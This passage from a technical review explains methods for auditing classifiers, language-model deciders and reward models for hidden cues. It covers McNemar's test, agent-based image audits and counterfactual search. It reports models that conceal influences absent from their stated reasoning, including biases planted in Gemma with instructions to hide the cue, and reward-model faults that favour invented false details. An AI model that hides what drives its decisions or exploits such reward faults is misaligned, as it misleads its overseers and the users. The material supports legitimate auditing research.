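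The same last-layer method did not improve BERT's performance on HANS, even though it cut BERT's average response to the edits by 62%. A developer checking a repair should therefore test it on new distinguishing inputs as well as on the edited pairs.

Ravuru and Srivastava kept the edited texts out of the training data so that they could still use them for testing. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) gives another reason for caution about training on edited texts. It studied edits that change the label on purpose by altering the features that really determine it. If there are several such features and the edits alter only one, the model can learn to rely on that one and neglect the rest. The paper proves that under certain conditions this makes the model less accurate than it would have been without any edited data.

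### Language models that approve and reject people

A general-purpose language model acts as a classifier when someone asks it to approve or reject each item in a set. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, make decisions about job interviews, loans and university admissions. The models explained their reasoning before answering, so the researchers could also check whether the explanations mentioned the cue.

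OpenAI's language model o3 proposed the candidate cues. Each task had between 1,336 and 2,500 applications, and o3 received only 30 of them, three from each of ten groups of similar applications. It received none of the target's decisions. For each cue, o3 wrote a description and instructions for adding the cue to an application and removing it. GPT-4.1-mini followed those instructions to write each application with and without the cue, and the target made a decision on both versions. Each cue was tested on 766 to 2,500 applications, so nearly all of the evidence came from applications that o3 had not used to propose the cue.

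In one such pair, the loan applicant was a janitor with a stated income of $156,564. When the text described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income "exceptionally high for a janitor", raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When the text described him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved him. Overall, its approval rate was 6.0 percentage points higher for the versions with a minority ethnicity.

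### McNemar's test

One reversed decision proves little, because these models' output is partly random and they may classify the same text differently on a second run. The study therefore used McNemar's test, published by the psychologist Quinn McNemar in 1947, to check whether decisions reversed more often in one direction than the other.

Take invented counts for 2,500 loan applications, each in a version that mentions a minority religion and a version that mentions a majority one:

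| | Majority version approved | Majority version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Minority version approved | 1,300 | 221 |
| Minority version rejected | 129 | 850 |

The target treated both versions alike in 2,150 pairs, and these carry no evidence of a preference. The other 350 are *discordant pairs*. If religion made no difference, each of them would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Tossing 350 coins gives about 175 heads, with a standard deviation of √350 / 2, or about 9.4. A count of 221 is 4.9 standard deviations too high. McNemar's statistic is the square of that distance, and it simplifies to

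χ² = (221 − 129)² / (221 + 129) = 8,464 / 350 ≈ 24.2.

A value this large would arise by chance about 9 times in 10 million. The effect size is (221 − 129) / 2,500, or about 3.7 percentage points. These figures are close to those Arcuschin and colleagues found for religion with Claude Sonnet 4, which favoured minority religions by 3.7 points.

The 350 reversals amount to 14% of applications, far more than the net 3.7 points. The test can't show how many of the reversals are random. Religion might have changed the decision for 92 people, or for more than 92, with some pushed in the opposite direction.

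The formula relies on an approximation that becomes inaccurate when there are few discordant pairs. An auditor with ten such pairs, split nine to one, can instead calculate the exact coin-toss probability, which gives a p-value of 0.021. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions of the test and found this exact one too cautious. They favour a "mid-p" version, which counts the observed split at half weight and gives 0.012 in the same case.

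### Many cues and several looks

An auditor who tests 50 cues that the target ignores, each at the 5% level, has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. Arcuschin and colleagues use the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides 0.05 by the number of cues. With 50 cues, each must have a p-value of 0.001 or less, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%. The Bonferroni correction is stricter than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure that UNMASK applies to the training data.

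UNMASK does not correct its paired tests for multiple comparisons. A Bonferroni correction for ten cues would lower the significance threshold to 0.005, and one confirmed cue per classifier would no longer be significant, based on the reported p-values.

Running every test on every application would also be expensive, so the study works in stages. It starts with up to 200 applications and roughly doubles the number each time. Checking the results at every stage creates more chances for a false alarm, and to make up for this the study demands much stronger evidence early on. At a stage where a fraction *t* of the applications has been used, the p-value must be below

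2 × (1 − Φ(*z* / √*t*)),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*, and *z* is the cutoff for the final stage. For a final threshold of 0.001, *z* is 3.29. Halfway through, a cue would need a p-value of about 3 in a million to stop early as a finding. The study also abandons a cue once simulations give it less than a 1% chance of ever reaching significance. These rules saved about a third of the cost, which came to roughly $5,000 for 52 findings.

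Some of the 52 findings reflect the same bias. In the hiring task alone, six cues were versions of gender, some signalled by pronouns and others by first names. Every gender effect in the study favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured minority applicants. The few other cues included Spanish fluency for hiring, and English proficiency and a formal tone for loans.

The effect sizes that Arcuschin and colleagues report for hiring are probably somewhat too high. They describe them as lower bounds because the strict thresholds suppress borderline findings, but this reduces the number of findings and probably inflates their size. With 1,600 pairs and a threshold of 0.001, an effect has to be about 4.6 points to have an 80% chance of detection, if a fifth of the pairs are discordant. The average effect found was 3.4 points, and true effects of that size will often pass the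 threshold only when chance has made them look larger.

### Why a third of the intervals include zero

The study also gives a 95% confidence interval for each effect, but only 35 of the 52 intervals (67%) exclude zero. For example, GPT-4.1's preference for women in the loan task is 1.7 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 4.2. This seems odd because every finding had to pass a test far stricter than the 5% level, and intervals based on the same calculation would all have excluded zero.

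The paper doesn't explain the mismatch, but the likely cause is that it used the Agresti–Caffo method for the intervals, which is designed for two separate groups of people. This method treats the 2,500 minority versions and 2,500 majority versions as if they came from 5,000 unrelated applicants, so it counts the large differences between applicants, in income or credit history, as noise. McNemar's test avoids that noise by comparing each applicant only with themselves.

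Suppose the effect were smaller, with the decision changing in one direction for 80 of 2,500 pairs and in the other for 30, a net effect of 2.0 points. McNemar's p-value is about 2 in a million, and an interval that accounts for the pairing runs from 1.2 to 2.8 points. If the target approves about half of all applications, an interval that treats the two versions as separate groups runs from −0.8 to 4.8 points, which includes zero. The wide intervals are therefore a poor reason to dismiss a third of the findings.

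### Whether the stated reasoning cites the cue

The study was looking for influences that the models leave out of their explanations, so it first dropped any cue that the target cited as a reason in more than 30% of its responses to the original applications. It then applied the same limit to the discordant pairs, where the cue may have changed the decision. GPT-5-mini checked the responses for cited cues and agreed with human annotators on 84 of 100 samples.

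Someone auditing a classifier for proxies should also check the cues dropped from the final list. In one test, changing a job applicant's address to the employer's city raised acceptance by 20 points, several times more than any cue on the list did. Location was dropped because the model's output explicitly mentioned it, but the employer may still not want it to count that much.

The filter can also hide what it is meant to find. Under the study's definition, a model has "verbalized" a cue even if it mentions the cue only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes noted a loan applicant's demographics and called them "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the demographics still influenced its decision, its explanation would be false, and the filter would remove the evidence.

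To measure recall, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in Gemma 3 27B by instructing it to approve or reject according to some cue without mentioning that cue. The method found 34 of 40 secret biases and identified the direction of each correctly. It missed the other six because GPT-5-mini classified the cue as one the model had cited. In another 40 cases, the researchers instructed the model to state its bias openly, and the filter correctly removed them all. But the planted cues came from the method's own list of suspects, so the 85% recall doesn't account for cues the method might fail to propose. Results also varied between runs on a smaller Gemma model. All five runs found a gender effect, but only two found an effect for minority ethnicity.

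### Edits that change more than the cue

All of these statistics depend on the pairs differing only in the suspected cue. If the edit that removes a fence also blurs the cow, a large sample will only make the auditor more confident in the wrong conclusion. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which had a model reverse a reviewer's opinion of one feature of a product, found edits that also changed the price or even the product. Another edit turned "easy to use" into "bad laptop", which changes the overall opinion without mentioning ease of use.

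One remedy is to have another model inspect the pairs. In Arcuschin and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 rated up to 100 pairs for each cue on a five-point scale, and the study kept a cue only if at least 75% of its pairs scored 4 or 5. This removed 235 of 556 cues, including nearly two thirds of those for hiring. For instance, pairs meant to vary the prestige of a school also varied the type of degree, comparing a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year degree from a community college. A human's ratings of 75 pairs were within one point of the model's in 80% of cases, but this is a loose measure of agreement because a one-point difference can change whether a pair passes.

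Inspecting pairs can identify bad ones, but some cues may be impossible to vary without also changing relevant content. In the same study, the shortened résumés were 35% shorter on average and had lost job details and achievements, so an employer could reasonably prefer the longer versions for their content. The study therefore dropped résumé length, one of the most familiar proxies, and has no finding on it.

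A second remedy is to edit both versions, so that both have the side effects of editing. UNMASK compares a human's sentence with GPT-4o's rewrite of it, so the two also differ in whatever ways human and machine prose generally differ. *RATE* (2024), a method for studying reward models, rewrites a text to change the cue, rewrites the result to change it back, and compares the two rewrites. Because the language model has rewritten both, side effects such as smoother grammar or a lost detail should largely cancel out. The hiring pairs get some of this benefit because GPT-4.1-mini writes both versions. In one pair meant to vary race, Geoffrey Sullivan became Keisha in one version and Emily in the other, so both versions also changed his gender.

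The measured effect of one cue can include the effects of others, because GPT-4o usually removed all the suspected cues in a text at once. On CivilComments, removing religious words lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 points, but some of those edits will also have removed an insult. Ravuru and Srivastava accept that their figures are upper limits for each cue. They also ran a stricter test on CivilComments that removed one cue and kept the others. On BERT, nine of the ten cues passed, all except interjections (p = 0.068).

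Removing one cue at a time can also miss cues that the classifier uses. Suppose a comment contains a religious word and an insult, and the target rates it 90% likely to be toxic. The rating is 88% without the religious word, 86% without the insult, and 30% without either. An auditor who removed only one cue at a time would conclude that neither matters much, while one who only removed both together would attribute the full 60-point drop to each. The auditor has to compare all four versions to see that either cue is enough on its own to keep the rating high. Testing every combination of ten cues would take 1,024 versions of each text, so in practice an auditor has to choose the few combinations that occur most often.

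## Auditing image classifiers with agents that run experiments

The tests on text began with a list of suspected cues, and a line of code could check whether a sentence contained one. No simple line of code can tell whether a photo contains grass, and someone auditing a finished vision model may never see its training data. A general model with a set of tools can do the audit as an *agent*, meaning that it chooses its own actions over many steps. It suggests a cue, makes pictures with and without it, reads the vision model's scores and decides what to try next.

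### How an agent investigates a suit detector

Li and colleagues illustrate their agent, SAIA, with a target that scores photos on whether they contain a suit. SAIA uses the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write short Python programs that call its tools. The tools can return the target's score for any image, retrieve the highest-scoring images from a fixed collection, generate an image from a description, edit an existing image, and summarise what several images have in common.

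SAIA started with the highest-scoring photos (0.82, 0.79 and 0.75) and looked for features that might explain their scores. A test of black suits gave mixed results (0.75, 0.63 and 0.22). A test of corporate settings gave 0.83, 0.39 and 0.76, and SAIA concluded that the target relied on those settings.

That is a weak basis for a conclusion, so SAIA next has to predict the scores of new pictures. A separate copy of the language model writes ten descriptions of suits that should score high if the conclusion is right, and ten that should score low. An image generator turns the descriptions into pictures, and the target scores them. In this case, some office pictures scored low and some of the others scored high, so SAIA went back to experimenting, using these results as new evidence. It tried the camera angle, then compared men with women, and concluded that the target gives higher scores to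 suits worn by men. This time the prediction held, with example pictures scoring 0.65 to 0.75 where high scores were expected and 0.17 to 0.27 where low scores were expected.

SAIA stops when the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart, which usually takes two to four rounds, or after ten rounds. A ten-round run costs about $3. SAIA needs only black-box access, but the target must return a score, not just a label.

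### From MAIA to SAIA

Most of this design comes from MAIA, which Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) presented in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*. MAIA ran on GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could process images, and had nearly the same tools. One tool sent images to a fresh copy of GPT-4V without including the current hypothesis, so that the hypothesis would not bias the descriptions.

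Rott Shaham and colleagues mostly used MAIA to describe single neurons, the small units that make up a network, but they also used it to make a network rely less on a proxy, the background of a photo. The network had been trained to tell four dog breeds apart on photos where each breed usually appeared against its own kind of background. MAIA experimented on 50 neurons in the last layer and picked 22 that seemed to respond to a breed whatever the background. A classifier that used only those 22 scored 83.7% on photos with the backgrounds switched, up from 73.1% for the original network. A standard statistical method for choosing 22 neurons reached 75.7%. The same method reached 86.5% when it was given photos in which breed and background weren't linked, but MAIA had no such photos.

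Rott Shaham and colleagues warned that MAIA still needed a person to watch for confirmation bias and for conclusions based on too few pictures. SAIA's prediction step is a response to that problem. MAIA's design remains in use in *AnyBottle* (2026), which has a compact version of MAIA's prompts for vision-language models that run on local hardware.

### 130 detectors with a planted cue

To find out how often SAIA is right, Li and colleagues built 130 targets, each with a planted cue. The 18 kinds of cue are two genders, two age groups, five colours, two materials, six settings and the object's state, such as a kite in flight. About thirty of the targets reverse a stereotype, such as a tie detector that responds more strongly when the wearer is a woman.

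Li and colleagues did not train these targets to rely on anything. They joined two existing models with a rule. For a bird detector that relies on beaches, an object detector called Grounding DINO first looks for a bird and gives a score *O*. If it finds one, another model, SigLIP, checks for a beach. (For gender and age, a face classifier called FairFace does the checking.) The target's score is then

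- *O*, if there is a bird on a beach;
- (1 − α) × *O*, if there is a bird but no beach;
- a random number between 0 and 0.1, if there is no bird.

The number α sets how strongly the target relies on the cue. Li and colleagues call α the multiplier in the paper's main text, which would make 0.9 a mild penalty, but they give the formula above on their conference poster. The paper's appendix mostly agrees with the poster. It shows accuracy collapsing as α rises, although one line describes α = 1 as "no discount". Under the formula, a bird in a field with *O* = 0.8 scores 0.40 when α is 0.5 and 0.08 when α is 0.9. Pictures with no bird can also score 0.08, so at α = 0.9 the target is effectively a detector of birds on beaches.

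With this construction, researchers know what the target relies on. They can be less sure with trained targets. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect a bluish veil on skin lesions, then audited it by generating images in which they varied one feature at a time. The audit pointed to blood vessels and pigmentation instead of the veil. The classifier may in fact have relied on those features, because the veil was so rare that the two groups of training images differed more in their blood vessels than in the veil. When Rahman and colleagues trained 16 new classifiers on images matched on the other features, the audit found the intended feature in all of them.

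Li and colleagues' method produces unrealistically simple targets. A trained network usually combines many partial cues, while each of these targets has a single planted cue that has an ordinary name and is either present or absent. SAIA's instructions also make the search easier. They list settings and demographics among the biases to look for, and they give two examples, a preference for white dogs and a preference for surfboards on a beach, that overlap with the planted cues, which include white objects and beaches.

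Like *AuditBench*, the benchmark has no sound targets, so it can't measure a false positive rate. SAIA might well report a bias in a sound detector, because it is instructed to reveal biases and returns its best conclusion even if none passes within ten rounds.

### The predictiveness score

Li and colleagues grade a conclusion with a test much like the one SAIA runs on itself. They generate ten pictures that should score high according to the conclusion and ten that should score low, then use a threshold to sort the target's actual scores into high and low. The *predictiveness score* is the share of the 20 pictures that the conclusion predicted correctly. If eight of the first ten score high and nine of the others score low, the predictiveness score is 17/20, or 85%.

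A worthless description would score 50% on average. It would score 75% or more by luck about 2% of the time, and the best of ten such descriptions would do so 19% of the time. Averages over 130 targets vary much less.

Li and colleagues compared SAIA with three baselines. The first describes the target's highest-scoring images in a single pass, without experiments. The second is a MAIA-style agent that has the same tools and language model as SAIA and runs experiments, but never checks its conclusion. The third runs ten of these agents and keeps the description with the best predictiveness score. SAIA's average score rose over the rounds and approached the score of the true description. It ended above all three baselines at both α = 0.9 and α = 0.5. Its lead over the best of ten independent runs suggests that learning from a failed prediction helps more than starting over.

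SAIA's lead is smaller on a more independent measure. GPT-4 saw the true description of each planted cue next to two candidates, one from SAIA and one from a baseline, and chose the closer match. At the strong setting, it preferred SAIA's description 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the baseline, compared with 50% by chance. SAIA would score 60% if its description were clearly better for one target in five and the judge picked at random for the rest. The predictiveness score is probably biased toward SAIA, because SAIA revises its conclusions until they pass a very similar test.

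Experiments don't always help. In a LessWrong post, *automating interpretability with agents*, an agent that ran experiments to explain features inside a language model scored 82%, while a method without experiments scored 84%. That agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and a current model would probably do better with the same tools. Better tools also help. Rott Shaham and colleagues improved MAIA's descriptions just by replacing its image generator.

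### When either of two cues is enough

Li and colleagues also built ten targets with two cues each. Five give a full score only when both cues are present, such as a bench that is wooden and on a beach. The other five accept either cue. The numbers of targets, out of five, were:

| | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues required, SAIA | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Both cues required, MAIA-style agent | 0 | 4 | 1 |
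| Either cue enough, SAIA | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Either cue enough, MAIA-style agent | 0 | 2 | 3 |

SAIA found both cues in 80% of cases when the target required both, and in 20% when either was enough. Suppose a bench detector's two cues are wood and a beach setting, and SAIA concludes that it relies only on wood. If the detector requires both cues, wooden benches in parks and offices score low, so SAIA has to keep looking. If either cue is enough, wooden benches score high everywhere, and metal benches score low unless the image generator happens to put one on a beach. Even if that happens once, 19 of the 20 predictions are right, and SAIA stops without finding the beach cue.

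Li and colleagues think this early stopping is the likely cause of the 20% figure, but it can't be the whole explanation. SAIA stopped with exactly one correct cue for only one target, and for three it found neither. Editing one feature at a time can mislead the agent, as in the earlier example of the religious word and the insult. A wooden bench on a beach keeps its full score when the agent removes either cue alone. For this target, SAIA identified "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings" as the cue, presumably because such benches are often wooden.

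Li and colleagues suggest a branching search that would force the agent to look for further cues. In a simple version, once the agent has found the wood cue, every later test would use only metal benches, so that the beach cue would stand out. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) does something similar, but removes the cue from the classifier rather than from the pictures. It uses a fixed pipeline rather than an agent that chooses its own steps. General models caption the images a classifier gets wrong or is unsure about and those it gets right most confidently, then infer suspected cues from the differences. The pipeline tests each cue by editing images, retrains the classifier to ignore the confirmed ones, and repeats the process. One test used bird photos in which both the background and a watermark correlated with the label. In one training run, the pipeline found the watermark only after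 the classifier had stopped relying on the background.

Correcting for only the first cue can also make the second more harmful. When Alavi trained a classifier to ignore the background, its accuracy on photos with a misleading watermark but a typical background fell from 97.3% to 93.5%, because the background had been helping the classifier reach the right answer despite the watermark. Accuracy on the worst group of photos still rose from 66.5% to 93.4%, so the partial repair was worth making.

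When a classifier uses more cues, an auditor should measure changes in its score as well as its answer. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight added cues, such as a border or a tint. Changing one cue rarely changed the answer, because the other seven outweighed it. A test that counted changed answers found no cues in three of five training runs, while one that measured the shift in the score found all eight. Scores would not have helped SAIA with the benches, because their on-off rule leaves the score unchanged until both cues are gone, so the benchmark may be harder to audit in this respect than a real network.

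### Pedestrians at a crossing

Li and colleagues ran SAIA on a version of the object detector YOLOv8 trained for autonomous driving. SAIA concluded that the model detects pedestrians best when they are walking, seen from the side, at an urban crossing. Generated pictures that fitted this description scored 0.54 on average, while pictures of other pedestrians scored 0.33. Among real photos that Li and colleagues then chose, those with the same features averaged 0.49 and those without them averaged 0.07.

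If the finding is right, YOLOv8 is least confident about people who step into the road where there is no crossing, a situation in which a car needs to detect them reliably. The real photos make it less likely that the effect is a quirk of the image generator. But they are not counterfactual pairs, so people photographed away from a crossing may also be farther away or half hidden behind parked cars, which could account for part of the larger gap. SAIA's conclusion also combines pose with location, and the averages don't separate the two. The next step would be to edit the crossing out of photos without changing the person, then apply the paired tests already described for text.

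The finding about CLIP and teachers is weaker. Pictures that fitted SAIA's description had an average score of 0.22 for matching the word "teacher", compared with 0.17 for those that didn't. For real photos, the averages were 0.25 and 0.23. CLIP's scores tend to fall in a narrow range, so even a small gap could matter. But SAIA's description attributes the scores to "authority signals in conventional classroom settings", and these averages can't show whether authority affects them.

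### Pictures that don't match the request

When an agent requests an image of a bench without a beach, the image tool may not produce one. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that their editing tool sometimes removed the wrong object or left the intended one in place. They instructed MAIA to phrase edits positively, for example to replace a bow tie with a plain shirt instead of removing it, but some edits still failed. Li and colleagues tested SAIA by blanking half of its requests to the image generator, and SAIA detected the problem in 80% of those trials. However, a blank request produces an unrelated picture, which is easier to detect than an incomplete edit that leaves the beach faintly visible.

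Newer tools have the same problem. Alavi had an image model edit backgrounds and a vision-language model check the results. Only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed the check had changed the kind of background. When an edit fails like this, the target's score stays the same, so the agent may rule out a cue that the target does use.

Edits can also produce false alarms. Alavi tried 30 placebo edits, such as replacing a background with another of the same type. The pipeline's original test wrongly confirmed ten of them, but it confirmed none once an edit had to move the score more than a placebo did. In the skin images that Rahman and colleagues generated, turning up pigmentation increased the bluish veil even more than it increased pigmentation. They also audited 18 classifiers trained on randomly shuffled labels, which left no real link between skin features and melanoma to learn, and still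 found statistically significant effects. Real melanoma classifiers responded to the pigmentation change about four times as strongly as these did, on a common scale. That comparison is better evidence than significance alone, and an agent's user could make it by running the agent on a few targets trained on shuffled labels.

### Cues the auditor doesn't expect

SAIA's predictiveness scores were lower for targets that reverse a stereotype, such as a skateboard detector that prefers women, than for the stereotypical versions. This was true at both strengths, though the scores still rose over the rounds. Li and colleagues think the gap probably arises because the language model's own expectations narrow the hypotheses it considers. An agent that associates suits with men will test for men early, but that association doesn't help it find a detector that prefers women in suits and may delay the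 search.

These targets are a useful check on the other results, because an agent can guess that a suit detector prefers men without learning anything from its experiments. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may also appear skilled because it has memorised earlier analyses. Neither stereotypes nor memory of the literature would lead an agent to conclude that a skateboard detector prefers women.

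The image generator may be partly responsible, because it is also biased toward typical combinations. Asked for "a person wearing a tie", it nearly always drew a man. Li and colleagues varied this bias while SAIA investigated a tie detector that prefers men. SAIA found the preference every time, but needed more rounds when the generator drew mostly men, probably because it then had few pictures of women for comparison. The predictiveness score also depends on generated pictures, so some of the gap may come from the generator's failure to draw unusual combinations. The results fit the idea that bias toward typical combinations limits the search, but they don't show how much of that limit comes from the language model.

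In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a text-only task adapted from a 1960 psychology experiment. In the original, people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to discover a hidden rule by proposing other triples. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 is told that this fits the rule, but learns little if the rule is just "increasing numbers". Trying 1, 2, 3 would expose the mistake. In all eleven set-ups, the models more often proposed triples that fitted their current guess than triples that contradicted it. Among models that reason before answering, prompts that encouraged them to look for counterexamples raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. The best of these models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, improved only from 73% to 78%, so stronger auditors may have less of this problem.

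SAIA's ten low-scoring predictions already force it to look for counterexamples. But they vary the cue it has thought of, and may never test one it hasn't. Its hypotheses for a single target were, on average, less alike in wording than the true descriptions of all 130 targets, but even a long and varied list can omit a surprising cue.

Other methods draw candidate cues from the images or the classifier itself. *S²COPE* (2026) trained a model to name visual concepts in a collection of skin photographs where coloured calibration patches often appear beside benign lesions. The model produced phrases such as "green circular patch" without being told about the patches. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) uses white-box access to look for concepts that a classifier relies on to recognise a class but that rarely appear with that class in a broader set of photos. An agent could start from the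 concepts either method finds and test cues it would not have thought of itself.

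## Auditing reward models for unwanted preferences

A bird detector that relies on beaches gets some photos wrong, but a reward model with a similar fault can pass it on to another model. A reward model takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). For a training pair in which people preferred answer *y*⁺ to answer *y*⁻, developers usually minimise

−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)),

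where σ converts the difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer the first answer.

Developers then use the scores to shape the answers of a language model, called the *policy*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In *best-of-N sampling*, a simpler method, the policy writes N answers and a program keeps the highest-scoring one. Both methods select for whatever raises the score, even if that doesn't make the answer better.

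Searching the preference data can show which habits people's choices reward, but a reward model also gets some of its preferences from the existing language model that developers normally build it from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on Llama and Gemma and found that, after training on more than 630,000 preferences, they could still differ strikingly in how they scored words about agency (roughly, personal achievement) and communion (ties to other people). An auditor therefore has to test the reward model itself.

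### Two measures for each suspicion

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used language models to search for attributes that raise the reward but make the answer worse. They tested Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model with public weights. Open-ended questions have no answer key, so they used a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge which answers were worse. The judge's preferences stand in for the intended objective.

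For each suspected attribute *A*, a language model edits an answer *y* to produce a counterfactual pair: *f*₁(*y*), which has the attribute, and *f*₀(*y*), which doesn't. Its instructions are to change as little as possible, keep the length, style and tone, and leave any mistakes in place. The two measures are

*R*(*A*) = E[*r*(*x*, *f*₁(*y*)) − *r*(*x*, *f*₀(*y*))]

*J*(*A*) = Pr(the judge prefers *f*₁(*y*) to *f*₀(*y*)),

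where E is the average over prompts and answers. *R*(*A*) is how much the attribute adds to the reward, and *J*(*A*) is its win rate with the judge. An attribute is suspicious if *R*(*A*) is above 0 and *J*(*A*) is below 0.5.

To save money, Wang and colleagues used the original answer as *f*₀(*y*), since most of the attributes were rare in ordinary answers. One exception was telling believers in conspiracy theories that their vigilance is responsible, which 33% of the original answers already did. Both versions in those pairs have the attribute, so the measured effect is probably too small.

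### Propose, test and vary

The search began with 20 handwritten topics, such as Python debugging and requests for an opinion on political events. Six language models, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, answered synthetic prompts on each topic, and the reward model Skywork-V2-8B scored the answers. Another language model then read several answers to the same prompt, ranked by reward, and proposed attributes that might explain the ranking.

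Wang and colleagues reversed the scores before showing them to this model, so that the answers with the highest reward appeared to have the lowest. A model looking for the causes of a low score tends to suggest flaws, and the search is for flaws that the reward model scores highly. UNMASK takes the opposite approach and hides the labels so that they can't influence the suggestions.

The search started with 64 attributes per topic and ran for five rounds. Each round measured *R*(*A*) first to reduce calls to the judge, which were the main expense. It dropped the 40% of attributes with the lowest *R*(*A*), except any above 0. It then measured *J*(*A*) for the rest and dropped the 30% with the highest win rates, except any below 0.5.

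The search then kept the attributes nearest the *Pareto frontier*. An attribute is on the frontier if no other attribute has both a higher *R*(*A*) and a lower *J*(*A*). Suppose that attribute A adds 2.0 to the reward with a win rate of 0.4, B adds 1.0 with a win rate of 0.1, and C adds 0.9 with a win rate of 0.3. A and B are on the frontier because neither beats the other on both measures, but C is excluded because B has a higher reward and a lower win rate. The search selected the attributes on the frontier first, then those on the frontier of what remained, and so on until it had 16 attributes, or 10 in the last round.

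Between rounds, a language model wrote four variations on each surviving attribute, using its ancestors' scores. The parents remained candidates alongside their variations. Over five rounds, this process generated 320 attributes per topic.

### From a typing error to triple spaces

The strangest finding was that Skywork-V2-8B often gives a higher score to an answer with three spaces between its words. The idea developed from a single typing error in one of the sampled answers:

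| Step | Attribute | *R*(*A*) | *J*(*A*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Contains minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Contains repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Contains extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The reward model penalised the first two attributes, so a search that kept only the attributes with the highest reward would have dropped this line at the start. It probably survived because the judge gave these errors such low win rates. Doubled words had a win rate of 0.00, the lowest possible, so it would stay on the frontier unless another attribute with the same win rate had a higher *R*(*A*).

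Wang and colleagues then tested triple spaces on all 20 topics. The effect ranged from +2.37 for prompts seeking affirmation of a conspiracy theory to −3.68 for requests to draft a workplace email. It was positive for 13 topics and negative for seven, including Python debugging and school maths. The mean effect was only 0.07, so an auditor who pooled the topics would have concluded that spacing does not affect Skywork-V2-8B's scores.

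### Ten findings that passed both tests

The search produced 17 candidates, from 7 of the 20 topics. Wang and colleagues tested them on new prompts with three rewriting models: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. A candidate had to show an effect with at least two of the models, so Wang and colleagues used twice the middle of the three p-values as the combined p-value. After a Bonferroni correction for the 17 candidates, the combined p-value had to be below 0.01.

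Thirteen candidates significantly raised the reward, twelve significantly lowered the judge's opinion, and ten did both. These five show the range, with one figure per rewriter, in the order given above:

| Attribute | Topic | Added reward | Judge win rate | Significant for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | 1.27, 1.20, 1.00 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | Both |
| Unsourced quotation from a named official or agency | Made-up events | 1.29, 1.24, 1.10 | 0.18, 0.14, 0.08 | Both |
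| Suggests a mental health professional if the topic is distressing | Conspiracy theories | 2.80, 3.20, 2.46 | 0.21, 0.26, 0.17 | Both |
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | Python debugging | 0.96, 0.93, 0.88 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | Reward model |
| Long bullet points where short ones would suit | TikTok ideas | 6.37, 0.27, 0.99 | 0.33, 0.18, 0.27 | Judge |

The last row shows why one rewriter isn't enough. An auditor who used only GPT-5 mini would have reported long bullet points as by far the strongest bias in the study. The other two rewriters found little or no effect, so GPT-5 mini had probably changed something else as well.

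Using three rewriters doesn't help if they all introduce the same side effect. Several of Wang and colleagues' sample pairs start from a bare refusal, such as "I can't help with that." Adding advice about mental health to such an answer also makes it two or three times as long. Skywork-V2-8B may score a refusal higher when any sentence is added, since even "Hope this helps!", which has no content, can add nearly a point. To test this, the rewriter could add a harmless sentence of the same length as a placebo, like the ones Alavi used for images, and the auditor could subtract its effect.

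The finding about quotations led to a more serious one. The prompts in that topic ask about events that never happened, and the best answer is usually that the model can't confirm them. Wang and colleagues suspected that the made-up quotations were a special case, so they wrote a broader attribute by hand: specific invented details that are subtly false but not obviously wrong. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 ± 0.51, while the attribute's win rate with the judge was 0.156. On the scale that reward models usually learn, that increase corresponds to a 93% chance that people would prefer the version with the invented details. The search had found a real fault, but its description was too narrow, so a person should read the pairs behind each finding before naming the fault.

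### What the search is likely to miss

The search found no candidates for thirteen topics. To find out how much it misses, Wang and colleagues planted cues in an ordinary reward model: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headings, and bulleted or numbered lists. They used the same model in both roles, adding a fixed bonus to the score in the first role and subtracting it in the second when a cue was present. They then added random noise to both scores. They tested only the first step of the search, in which a language model reads scored answers and proposes attributes.

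The language model still proposed the right attribute when the noise was many times larger than the bonus, even though the scores then contained almost no information about the cue. Wang and colleagues infer that the model doesn't strictly propose attributes that separate high scores from low ones. It may be listing features that it noticed in the answers or already associates with reward models, and reward models are widely suspected of favoring all three planted cues. Recall for a cue as odd as triple spaces could be much lower.

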